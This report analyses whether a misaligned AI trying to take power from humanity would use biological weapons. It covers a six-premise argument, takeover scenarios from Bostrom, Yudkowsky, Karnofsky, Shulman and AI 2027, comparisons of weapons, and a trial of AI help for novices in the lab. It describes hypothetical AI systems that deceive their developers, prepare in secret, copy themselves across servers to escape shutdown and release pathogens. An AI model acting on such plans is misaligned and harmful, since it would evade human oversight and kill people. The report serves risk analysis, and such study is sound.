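# Why a misaligned AI might or might not use biological weapons

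## The argument and the terms it uses

Some writers argue that an AI system trying to take power from humanity would find biological weapons useful. A pathogen spreads from person to person, takes little heavy equipment to produce, and makes people ill while leaving computers and power stations intact. Other writers, several of whom take AI risk seriously, reply that power stations need people to run them, that a plague would probably leave survivors, and that a capable AI might get what it wanted more easily by other means. Because the dispute concerns future systems, it rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, supported by scenarios and expert opinion.

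Step by step, the argument runs:

1. An AI system, or a group of them acting together, has aims that conflict with human aims.
2. People can stop it from reaching those aims, for instance by switching it off, retraining it or building a rival.
3. A pathogen could remove those people, or the threat of one could deter them.
4. A pathogen costs the AI little compared with other weapons, and it leaves machines unharmed.
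5. The AI can carry on after the attack, with electricity, chips and repairs.
6. No cheaper or safer route leads to the same aims.

If all six hold, the AI has a reason to attack or to threaten an attack.

Each of the main objections applies to a particular step of the argument. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, doubts premise 1 and guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably. He also sees a problem with premise 2. A weak AI cannot overpower anyone, while one vastly superior to people has little to fear from them and little use for their labour. Controlling people is both possible and worthwhile only between these extremes, in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, which may not exist.

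Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, disputes premise 3. He thinks a bioweapon is unlikely to annihilate humanity cleanly, though he expects a biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a map of the arguments on both sides of the AI-risk debate, records one speaker's objection to premise 4, that bioweapons take hands-on expertise AI cannot supply. The same speaker adds that even capable actors avoid such weapons because they cannot protect themselves. That second point applies much better to armies and cults than to software, because pathogens cannot infect software.

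The best-known objection, which concerns premise 5, is that an AI that still depended on human infrastructure would not survive if civilisation collapsed. AI Impacts, a research group, raises this in response to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario in which everyone on Earth falls dead within the same second. It argues that an AI could defeat humanity this way without winning, because doing so to a society like today's would probably doom the AI too. Defenders of the argument answer that an AI could wait until robots and automated factories can keep it running.

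Bales gives the case against premise 6. If an AI used force, people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and in a world of many powerful systems they might ally with some against others. Nations often find that trade gets them what a neighbour produces at less risk than war does, and an AI might reach the same conclusion.

A successful objection to a premise does not always mean people are safer. If premise 6 fails because an AI can take power quietly, people survive the takeover but still lose control. If premise 5 fails, an AI that misjudged its dependence on people could still attack, and both would lose. Of the six premises, only the one about conflicting aims would remove the whole danger if it were false.

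### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. An AI takeover happens when misaligned systems seize effectively all power from humans, by force or deception. Bales distinguishes takeover from the worry that a group of humans will use AI to seize power for themselves, and from the worry that widespread AI will make the world too complex for people to understand or steer.

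Bales argues that it takes a separate argument to show that people lose power when AI systems gain it, because "power" has two senses. *Power-to* is the capacity to do things. A researcher who cures cancer gains it, and so do the patients. *Power-over* is the ability to make others act as they otherwise would not, and whoever holds it illegitimately takes something from the people subject to it. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern power-to. People lose power only if the systems also want control over them, or if the systems gather resources and reshape the world in ways that leave people without them.

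Bales then distinguishes three forms the loss could take. Domination is illegitimate power over people, so a basketball coach who commands a consenting team for its own good does not dominate it. Incapacitation is the loss of the means to build a decent daily life, such as food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Writers on takeover mostly use "disempowerment" to mean disenfranchisement, and this report does the same from here on. Disenfranchised people could still live comfortably. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy and give people no say in it.

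Extinction means the death of every human, which is a stricter condition than mass death or social collapse. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses the broader term "omnicide", which also covers the killing of almost everyone. A plague that killed 99 per cent of the world's people would leave some 80 million alive. Extinction would end all human influence, and Bales notes that disempowerment would remove a safeguard against extinction, because many decisions now lie with people who care whether humanity survives.

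However, the six premises do not imply that an AI would want everyone to die. Under premise 2, people are an obstacle to the AI only while they can stop it, so living people who have lost that ability are no longer in its way.

### Why an AI with unintended aims might seek power

Holden Karnofsky gives the standard explanation in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He uses "aim" to mean calculating the results of possible actions and picking those that fit a plan for reaching an outcome, which requires no feelings. The chess computer Deep Blue aimed at checkmate in this sense. A future assistant told to buy a great television at a great price might aim at that outcome in the same way, with far more actions available, including lying to the seller.

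AI systems could develop unintended aims because of the way developers train them. In training, a system tries something, a human or automated judge scores the result, and the system adjusts towards whatever scored well. If the judge holds a false belief, a system that answers honestly loses marks on questions about it, while a system that gives the answer the judge will believe scores well on those questions and equally well on the rest. Training therefore pushes systems, slightly but steadily, towards giving answers the judge will believe, and Karnofsky expects the same pressure on systems that carry out long plans.

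The last step in the argument is that a system with unintended aims would usually have reason to seek power, because it will get further with almost any aim if nobody can switch it off and it controls more money, computers and territory. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*, meaning that the same intermediate goals help achieve very different final goals. Karnofsky concludes that a system would probably bring disaster if it were strong enough to defeat humanity and aimed at something its makers did not intend.

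For this argument, he assumes that developers will keep using trial and error, push their systems to be ever more ambitious, and take no specific measures against the problem. He offers the last assumption as a starting point for analysis, not a forecast, and notes that estimates of the risk run from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent.

Bales reports that the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning disagree about the threat. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously, while Yann LeCun has called it "preposterously ridiculous". Bales lists several ways the reasoning could fail. Developers with imperfect control over a system's goals might still be able to give it a minimum of respect for people. Training might also instil something like moral prohibitions, which limit the means a system will use whatever its goals. A system could then have the wrong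 goals and still not use biological weapons, because it holds to a rule against mass killing.

Much also depends on the scope of an AI's aims. Bales contrasts an AI that wants to give one good piece of stock-market advice in the next minute with one that wants to make as much money as possible, forever. The first has no use for control of civilisation, but the second might consider even slight human interference worth removing. Bales thinks whether AI systems will acquire such open-ended aims is an open empirical question.

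### How pathogens entered the argument

The early versions of the argument concerned power in general. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI need not hate people to destroy them, since they are made of atoms it could use for something else. On this view, people might die even if they posed no threat, so the argument does not need premise 2. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann credit Yudkowsky's early work with the idea that a few misaligned systems might rapidly invent technologies far beyond anyone else's. They also give the reasoning behind premise 2: people would probably use their power to disable or correct misaligned systems, which gives those systems an incentive to disempower people.

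Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its philosophical form. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the argument, includes the premises that a superintelligence could bring all of Earth's resources under its control and that intelligence does not determine goals, so a highly intelligent system might have almost any goal. Bostrom also sketched a possible takeover. In a reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 8*, an AI improves itself, prepares in secret while behaving well, and then acts openly, "perhaps killing the humans at the outset", by means the outline does not specify. The same summary quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that Bostrom had assumed, without showing it, that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power.

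Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to be lethal, including that it could bootstrap itself to overpowering capabilities. His claim is about the danger in practice, and in MIRI's text of *AGI Ruin* he grants that science might solve every one of these problems given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

Karnofsky's companion essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Acting together, that many copies might overpower civilisation through sheer numbers. He grants that the off switch would hinder them, but doubts that it would stop them. The essay lists bioweapons as an example of advanced weaponry, alongside military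 robots and hacking.

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman said that an AI at an early stage would have a great deal of intellect but very few factories, so it would favour projects that depend on knowledge. He said biological weapons depend less on large amounts of physical equipment than other weapons of mass destruction do. He gave them a large role as a threat that could hold off countermeasures. He applied the argument only to an AI that starts a takeover early, perhaps because it risks being discovered or replaced by a newer model. If an AI could safely wait, people would build the robots for it, and it might then be able to take over just by ignoring an order.

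Later scenarios considered how an AI would manage after a takeover. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) imagines AI agents that study weapons of mass destruction and might also study robotics and chip manufacture, so they can rebuild what they need afterward, though it calls this scenario quite unlikely. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed forecast with two endings. In the worse one, the AI releases a bioweapon only after enough robots exist, a sequence that responds to the objection from dependence.

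Buterin was criticizing that ending. Replying in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) conceded that reality would probably be messier than a clean strike, but added that humanity's position would be grim anyway once governments trusted a deceptive superintelligence. Another commenter argued that such a system would probably find a better method than any people can think of. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI in Context, comparing the book with its own video version, notes that the book's story includes a global pandemic in several waves. *Why did you pick this setup?*, a supplement to the book, describes the plot as one arbitrary route among many to the same end.

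If the pathogen is only an illustration, showing that it would fail does little damage to the general case for AI takeover, but a scenario that features a pathogen is also no evidence that an AI would choose one. Shulman's point about equipment is a reason to expect an AI to make that choice, so it is more useful here than the longer and more vivid stories.

The argument was still current in October 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* held that none of these outcomes is certain, but that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were once hard to conceive of too. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the subject without considering it, but it doesn't support any particular premise.

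### People using AI, and AI acting for itself

Most public concern about AI and disease centres on a human attacker. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that almost every AI leader it had asked privately named a killer pathogen as the risk that worried them most. They feared that advanced models could help a "bad actor" make one before governments and companies had perfected ways to detect and stop it. Axios called the scenario plausible but not likely. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter on the danger of AI-derived bioweapons.

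Axios also cited a survey in which 272 researchers estimated a 12 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and other mass-harm capabilities, even with efforts to reduce the risk. A catastrophe in the survey meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, a threshold far below extinction. Neither the executives' fears nor the survey figure can serve as an estimate of how likely an AI is to release a pathogen for its own ends.

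Academic writers also separate misuse from misalignment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) puts AI-assisted pathogens under accidents and misuse, and treats an AI that pursues its own goals as a separate pathway. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses engineered pathogens under the heading of terrorism. Preventing misalignment may leave misuse untouched or even make it worse. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), an AI that faithfully shared human goals would have no reason to disempower humanity, but the people who controlled it could use it to subjugate everyone else.

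Whether the attacker is a terrorist or an AI matters a great deal to the six premises. A terrorist's hostile aims need no explanation, but he can fall ill. An AI can't, but someone has to explain why it would want to attack and how its data centres would keep running afterwards. Karnofsky observes that many people picture only the human case and find the idea of AI itself at war with humanity comical. The two cases can overlap, since an AI that can't do physical work itself might act through people it had paid, deceived or threatened. Such an attack still counts as misalignment if it serves the AI's aims.

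## Why pathogens harm people but not machines

Premise 4, that using a pathogen has little downside for an AI and spares its machines, relies on an *asymmetric vulnerability*, a difference between what harms people and what harms machines. A virus reproduces by entering a living cell and using the cell's machinery to copy itself. A computer chip has no cells, so a virus cannot infect it. If a disease killed everyone in a city overnight, the buildings, servers and power lines would still be intact the next morning.

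That would matter to an AI because it runs on some of those machines and could use many of the others. In his interview with Shulman, Patel pointed out that colonial powers had a reason to spare populations, since much of a region's value lay in its people, and he suggested that an AI would lack that reason. Shulman qualified this, answering that killing everyone would deprive an AI of workers who could, at least for a time, have built robots for it.

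### How other weapons compare

*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a forum post on how AI might disempower humanity, argues that an AI would need no exotic technology to kill people in large numbers. Advances in drones, cyberweapons, bioweapons and robots would be enough. The table compares weapons of these types with nuclear weapons. It covers only their direct effects, and leaves out later ones such as hospital closures and staff shortages at power stations.

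| Weapon | Direct harm to people | Direct harm to electronics and industry | Ability to aim | Ability to stop once begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen that spreads between people | Potentially very high, and worldwide | None | Poor: it spreads far beyond the first people infected | Poor, unless a vaccine or treatment exists |
| Nuclear explosion near the ground | Very high in the area hit | Very high in the area hit | Good for a place, poor for particular people in it | The attacker can hold back further weapons, but the other side may fire its own |
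| Nuclear explosion at high altitude | Little or none | Widespread but patchy | Poor: the pulse covers a whole region | None: the pulse ends almost at once and the damage remains |
| Cyberattack | Usually none | Anything from none to serious | Often good, though code that copies itself can reach unintended machines | Good while the attacker controls the code, poor if it spreads by itself |
| Armed robots | High where they operate | Low, unless the attacker targets machines | Good | Good, as long as the robots obey orders |

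Armed robots could also kill people and spare machines. A robot can shoot a guard without damaging the server behind him, and its controller can call it off. Shulman expects AI to make weapons much more accurate. He recalls that the American military inflicted losses at a ratio of something like 100 to 1 in its initial invasions in the Iraq wars, largely because its weapons hit their targets. Policy researchers take the possibility of a robot attack seriously, and *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes exercises that RAND, an American research organisation, built around a "robot insurgency". But someone has to manufacture the robots first. An AI that already commanded an army of them would have much less use for a disease, so the case for pathogens over robots depends on the equipment each requires.

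Unlike a pathogen, a cyberattack can give an AI control of a machine. A pathogen doesn't damage a server, but it also leaves whoever ran the server in control of it. However, a cyberattack doesn't remove the people who could walk into the building and disconnect the server.

Pathogens' greatest weakness as weapons is that they are hard to aim. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts conventional weapons, which have localised effects, with engineered pathogens, which can copy themselves and spread around the world. That spread would help an AI that wanted everyone dead, but it would be a serious problem for one that needed some people alive, because the disease could also infect the engineers who keep the power on. Poor aim may deter human attackers too. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, an essay on why biological attacks are so rare, suggests that more selective pathogens,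 if they ever became feasible, could appeal more to certain actors.

Shulman describes one way around the problem, in which an AI chooses who survives by developing a countermeasure and giving it only to those who surrender. The AI would also have to produce the countermeasure and deliver it in time, which would take factories, transport and probably human help.

### Why nuclear weapons would damage an AI's own hardware

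A nuclear explosion near the ground wrecks computers much as it wrecks houses. The blast wave, a sudden jump in air pressure, knocks down walls and throws equipment about. The heat starts fires, which can gut a building that survived the blast. A data centre can also fail far from the worst damage, because its processors depend on cooling, transformers and cables.

When a nuclear weapon explodes high in the atmosphere, the air is too thin to carry a significant blast to the ground. *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts no direct deaths from the detonation. But radiation from the explosion knocks electrons loose from air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field deflects them, producing a burst of energy called an electromagnetic pulse. Metal conductors pick up the pulse as a surge of voltage. Sensitive microelectronics can burn out, and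 long cables can collect enough energy to damage large transformers.

An electromagnetic pulse would affect electronics much less evenly than in films, which tend to show everything shutting down at once. CSIS imagines three people standing together, each with a phone. One phone seems unaffected, another works again after a restart, and the third stops working for good.

Experts also disagree about how long a blackout would last. In 2008 an American congressional commission warned that a single electromagnetic pulse attack might shut down a large part of the electric grid, and that many people might eventually die because cities could no longer supply basic necessities. According to Power Magazine, a three-year study by the Electric Power Research Institute found that a pulse could damage grid electronics and cause a regional collapse, but did not support predictions of a nationwide blackout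 lasting months or years.

A pathogen harms people directly, and machines only because they depend on people. An electromagnetic pulse does nearly the opposite, so some strategists have considered it as a weapon against AI. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asked whether the United States could use it to stop an AI that had spread around the world. He found the effect on computing highly uncertain, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse considerably and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The power grid is more exposed. He also warned that other nuclear powers could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war.

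Vermeer argues that a pulse would make sense only if it did more harm to the AI's ability to reach its objectives than to humanity's efforts to survive. The reverse condition would apply to an AI considering a pathogen. Even though chips can't catch a disease, the AI would have to expect the disease to weaken human resistance more than the loss of human labour weakened the AI.

### Direct immunity and indirect exposure

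A virus cannot infect a chip, and nobody in the dispute has reason to deny that machines have this direct immunity. But an AI also has indirect exposure, which is the harm it suffers when the people it relies on fall ill, die or fight back, so direct immunity doesn't guarantee that it would come through a pandemic safely.

Today people operate power stations, repair transmission lines, replace failed servers and make the chips for new ones. Many of them would stop work before they died, because they were ill or afraid of becoming ill. Equipment would then begin to fail, some of it much sooner than the rest. *Why They Disagree* reports one speaker's view that superintelligence will arrive before AI systems can sustain and reproduce themselves without human infrastructure. If so, the objection to premise 5 would apply to the first superintelligent systems.

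The other form of indirect exposure is retaliation. A disease takes time to spread, and for much of that time soldiers, engineers and governments could still act. If they worked out that an AI was responsible, they could cut the power to its data centres or bomb them. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, another forum post, treats retaliation as a central difficulty for any AI that cannot kill everyone at once.

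If the AI waited until it had enough robots, as defenders of the argument suggest, the machines spared by the disease would be valuable to it. But that means sparing machines matters in fewer cases, because an AI with no robots could not operate the equipment left behind.

The opposite extreme is an AI with what Shulman calls a seed, a remote facility whose industrial equipment is flexible enough to make more parts than it loses to decay, and so to regrow an entire economy. An AI with several seeds could recover even if almost everything else were destroyed. Shulman says nothing would then stop it from using weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear weapons, in a mutually destructive way. It would have little need for a weapon that spared machines. But he also calls such a seed "a very extreme technological demand" because semiconductor supply chains are so large.

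A pathogen's ability to harm people but spare machines would therefore be most useful to an AI between these two cases, with enough robots to keep existing industry running but no way to rebuild it from nothing. An AI that used a pathogen before it had those robots would benefit little from the surviving hardware, except in the short time before it started to fail.

### What machines need and people do not

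Machines also depend on things that people can live without. People lived without electricity for almost all of their history, and some still do. Human bodies heal many injuries without spare parts, and people can reproduce without factories.

Small groups can also keep the species going. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes his RAND team's study of how an AI might cause human extinction. He writes that a population of only a few thousand could eventually revive humanity. The team judged that some people would probably survive even if an AI set off all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. It considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although isolated communities would be a major obstacle. The team also listed four things an AI would need to cause extinction, including the ability to keep operating without human support, because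 society would start to collapse before everyone was dead.

Many people, however, cannot do without machines. A large modern city depends on electricity for its water, food deliveries and hospitals, which is why the 2008 commission feared so many deaths. The human species can survive without electricity, as can communities that can feed themselves, but someone living in a large city might be no better prepared for a long blackout than a data centre with a backup generator.

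To run, AI systems need a constant supply of electricity and large amounts of specialised hardware. Shulman gives the example of a model whose parameters take up 80 terabytes. When he spoke, in 2023, the leading chips had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory each, so holding the model would take between 500 and 1,000 of them. Chips have improved since then, but a very large model still cannot run on a single home computer. Developers can distil some, but not all, of a large model's abilities into a smaller one, and Shulman thinks an AI would do so.

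An AI can copy its files in minutes and store them cheaply, but each additional running copy needs chips and power. Making more chips requires mines, chemical plants, precision machinery and chip factories, so an AI system can't at present reproduce on its own the way a human couple can.

A model stored on a disk can sit without power and run again later, provided the disk still works and a person or robot switches on a computer, whereas a person dies after a week without water. AI systems might also care less about losing individual copies. Shulman points out that developers constantly create and delete copies of a model during training, so he expects the goals that survive training to place little weight on the survival of any single copy. An AI with such goals could accept losing most of its data centres if some copies and the means to rebuild remained.

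### How easily people could find and destroy the machines

The largest AI systems run in big data centers that use a lot of power, and governments and companies know where most of these data centers are. Shulman said that if AIs revealed their intentions early, their large server farms would be "identifiable and more vulnerable". People could physically destroy the servers until the AIs either had infrastructure that did not depend on humans or had gained control of human society. He thought this relative weakness would fade as the AIs spread and built new kinds of chips.

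There are good reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Vox notes that current models already run across multiple data centres, and that a rogue system might copy itself to whatever servers it could reach. Stopping it could then mean shutting down large parts of the internet. Vermeer doubted that such a shutdown would be fully effective, because the internet has so many redundant connections. It would also disrupt services people need. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are already building emergency brakes for AI, but that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

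These points weaken Shulman's observation but do not refute it. An AI spread over a hundred data centres is harder to shut down than one in a single building, but each data centre is still a physical site that needs cables and electricity. People would have more trouble recognising that they needed to act, and agreeing to give up computers they also depended on, than physically shutting the sites down. The AI's physical vulnerability also strengthens Shulman's case that it would wait while people build the robots. A pandemic would endanger those workers, and if investigators traced it to the AI, people would also have a reason to shut it down.

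### Days, years and decades

In the first days after a release, the AI would have only a limited advantage. Its hardware would be undamaged, but nearly everyone able to destroy that hardware would still be healthy. Its safety would depend mostly on those people not knowing who was responsible. The AI's advantage could grow over the following weeks, as illness disrupted armies and governments while the servers kept running.

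Over years, people gain the advantage unless the AI is self-sufficient, meaning that it has the robots, mines, factories and power plants to maintain and expand itself without human labour. A dependent AI would lose machines it could not replace, while the survivors, though perhaps few and living in terrible conditions, could grow food and raise children. The AI would therefore gain nothing lasting from the enormous damage it had done.

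Over decades, the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether the AI was self-sufficient. If it was, new factories could build robots far faster than people could raise children, who take nearly twenty years to become adults. If it was not, there would probably be no working AI left. Even then, 5,000 survivors whose numbers doubled every 25 years would need about five centuries to reach today's population of roughly eight billion.

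## Self-replication and the resources a pathogen needs

Premise 4 also includes the claim that an AI needs few resources to use a pathogen compared with other weapons. An attacker has to produce only enough of a contagious pathogen to start an outbreak, because the people who catch it make more of it in their own bodies. With missiles, each additional one uses up more metal, fuel and labour.

### How copying replaces manufacturing

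A producer pays a fixed cost once and a marginal cost for every extra unit. A conventional arsenal has high costs of both kinds. With a pathogen that spreads between people, nearly all the cost is fixed. The attacker needs the knowledge, a laboratory and a first working version, but further copies cost almost nothing.

Suppose that each infected person infects two others. One case leads to two new cases in the first round of infection, 1,024 in the tenth and just over a million in the twentieth. No factory can expand its output like that. Real outbreaks soon fall behind this doubling because people become immune or start to avoid one another. The calculation shows why a few initial cases can matter, but it is a poor guide to how far a disease would spread.

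Shulman told Patel that bioweapons need less equipment than other weapons of mass destruction, giving centrifuges and uranium mines as examples of what they don't require. As evidence that AI could supply the necessary knowledge, he cited AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins without a new experiment for each one. But AlphaFold was trained on decades of laboratory results, and predicting a protein's shape is a much narrower task than predicting how a disease will behave in a population.

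*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on what happens as weapons-capable AI gets cheaper, argues that expertise makes up most of the cost of a biological weapon and that some non-state groups could afford the rest. By contrast, if an AI gave a group all the expertise needed for a nuclear weapon, the group would still have to pay for enrichment and large-scale manufacturing.

Making a pathogen still takes some resources, however. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, written by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, argues that even with AI tools, no one can manufacture a virus without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain. An AI without robots would have to get that access through people and companies, any of whom might notice something wrong. So Shulman's claim is best read as a comparison with nuclear weapons. A pathogen needs far less equipment, provided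 that knowledge is what past attackers lacked.

### The Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo

The Soviet biological weapons program was the largest test of that proviso. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated program of its kind that any nation has undertaken. It began in the 1920s and continued under the Russian Federation into at least the 1990s.

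Estimates of how many people worked in the programme vary widely. Shulman puts the number at about 50,000. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports a total of about 70,000 from Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, the programme's nominally civilian arm. The Federation of American Scientists has published a lower range of 25,000 to 32,000 at the peak. The estimates may differ partly because the sources count different people. Alibek's total includes about 10,000 scientists who worked on weapons against crops and livestock, and the Federation adds that Biopreparat split its staff roughly evenly between new weapons and cures.

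Even the lowest figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that biological weapons are cheap. Of the roughly 40,000 people who worked at Biopreparat by Alibek's count, only about 9,000 were scientists and engineers. More than three-quarters of the staff did other work, in a field that supposedly depends mainly on knowledge.

Shulman grants that the programme "did not develop that much", and he blames the technology of the day, which he considers far weaker than modern biotechnology. He may be right, but viruses copied themselves just as well in 1980 as they do now, so self-replication alone can't have made the weapon cheap. By his explanation, the low cost depends on modern biotechnology and on what AI adds to it.

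The Soviet case is also an imperfect test. Shulman notes that Soviet designers tried to build munitions that would spread a biological agent over large areas, which takes both hardware and bulk production. An attacker who relied on contagion would not need all of that, so some of the tens of thousands of people in the Soviet program were doing work that self-replication is supposed to make unnecessary.

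Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had plenty of money but relatively few people. It tried to make weapons from two biological agents and failed with both. *AI and Cheap Weapons* attributes these failures to the cult's poor understanding of the agents. The cult also had trouble with chemistry, and the nerve gas it released in the Tokyo subway was too impure to kill as many people as it could have. The essay concludes that technical help would have made Aum's weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal.

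The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Aum's failure shows that money cannot replace knowledge, but not that the cult would have succeeded if someone had corrected its known mistakes, because a project that gets past one mistake often runs into another. Aum also never tested the advantage that matters for premise 4, since neither of its biological agents spreads readily from person to person.

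### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The two cases don't show what kind of knowledge was missing. Some knowledge can be written down, and an AI can read it and pass it to every copy of itself within minutes. *Tacit knowledge* is skill that people acquire only through practice, such as a cook's sense of when dough has been kneaded enough. AI changes a great deal if biological work depends mainly on written knowledge, but much less if it depends mainly on tacit knowledge.

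Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that practice is important. She writes that instructions for most of the relevant techniques were published decades ago, yet biologists still describe an enormous gap between having instructions and carrying them out. People learn the work by failing repeatedly beside someone who has done it for years. Even measuring out small amounts of liquid can take a student more than 50 attempts. She adds that AI's contribution is limited "at least for now".

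Brent and McKelvey dispute this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, December 2025). They warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. A Norwegian ultranationalist carried out complicated chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and they take this as evidence that a motivated person can do difficult technical work from written guidance. They also talked with three AI models from 2024 and judged their laboratory guidance accurate. From this they concluded that such models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon.

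The Norwegian case is evidence against the idea that nobody can learn demanding technical work alone. It is weaker evidence about biology because, unlike chemicals, living material can die, mutate or become infected while someone is learning to handle it. In the conversations with the models, two people qualified to judge the advice found it good. This does not show whether a beginner could have followed it, which would have to be tested with beginners in a laboratory.

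### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks without a teacher. Three of the tasks, the core sequence, modelled the main steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to use only the internet. The others could also use the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group a participant was in.

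Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI helped or hindered them. In a companion study, subject experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without.

So few people finished that the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They therefore combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect is probably between a reduction of about a quarter and an increase to about 2.6 times. This analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison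 because they designed it after seeing the results, although the other models they tried gave broadly similar results.

The effect of a multiplier also depends on the starting probability. If a beginner has a 5 per cent chance of success, multiplying it by 1.4 gives 7 per cent.

The results were more favourable to AI when the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But the AI users lost some faith in the models over the weeks, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, ahead of any single model, which fits Olvera's description of a craft that people learn by watching.

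Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, put more of the blame on the models. Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI, concentrating on a planning decision that came before one of the hands-on tasks and needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got this decision right. The new review found that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded.

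The reanalysis partly supports both sides. Bad advice explains part of the poor result, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. But 17 of the 29 people who had a workable plan still failed. Those 29 may also have been the more careful participants, so the others might not do as well even with better advice.

### What the trial leaves open

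Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether they could acquire materials or set one up. The tasks were also simplified and separated, so finishing the core sequence did not mean that someone could run a whole project alone. These choices made the work easier than it would be in practice. But the trial may have understated what AI can do, because participants were often poor at getting useful answers, 40 per cent of the AI group never showed the models a picture, and newer systems have since appeared. The researchers caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

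One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, adds that the trial addressed only the danger that a beginner could use AI to do laboratory work he could not otherwise do. It did not study teams of experts with AI help, who would be harder to recruit and whose success would be harder to measure. According to the same post, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trial gives some reason to doubt that such scores predict what happens in a laboratory.

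In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). This shows that trained people ask AI models for such help, but not how much the models helped them.

A takeover attempt would differ from the trial in a more basic way, because the AI would be giving the instructions and would not have to wait for a confused student to ask the right question. It might also enlist people who already had the practical skills. It would then have to get them to do the work without understanding it or reporting it, and skilled people are the most likely to understand. It would also depend on their accounts of what had gone wrong, some of which would be mistaken. The trial did not measure how these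 advantages and difficulties would balance.

The trial's results do not translate directly into the risk from human attackers either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future version of the study found that AI made beginners five times as successful, forecasters would associate that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Evidently they thought that laboratory skill was only one of the obstacles.

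### Developers' thresholds

Several AI companies have set thresholds, levels of capability at which they judge that a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

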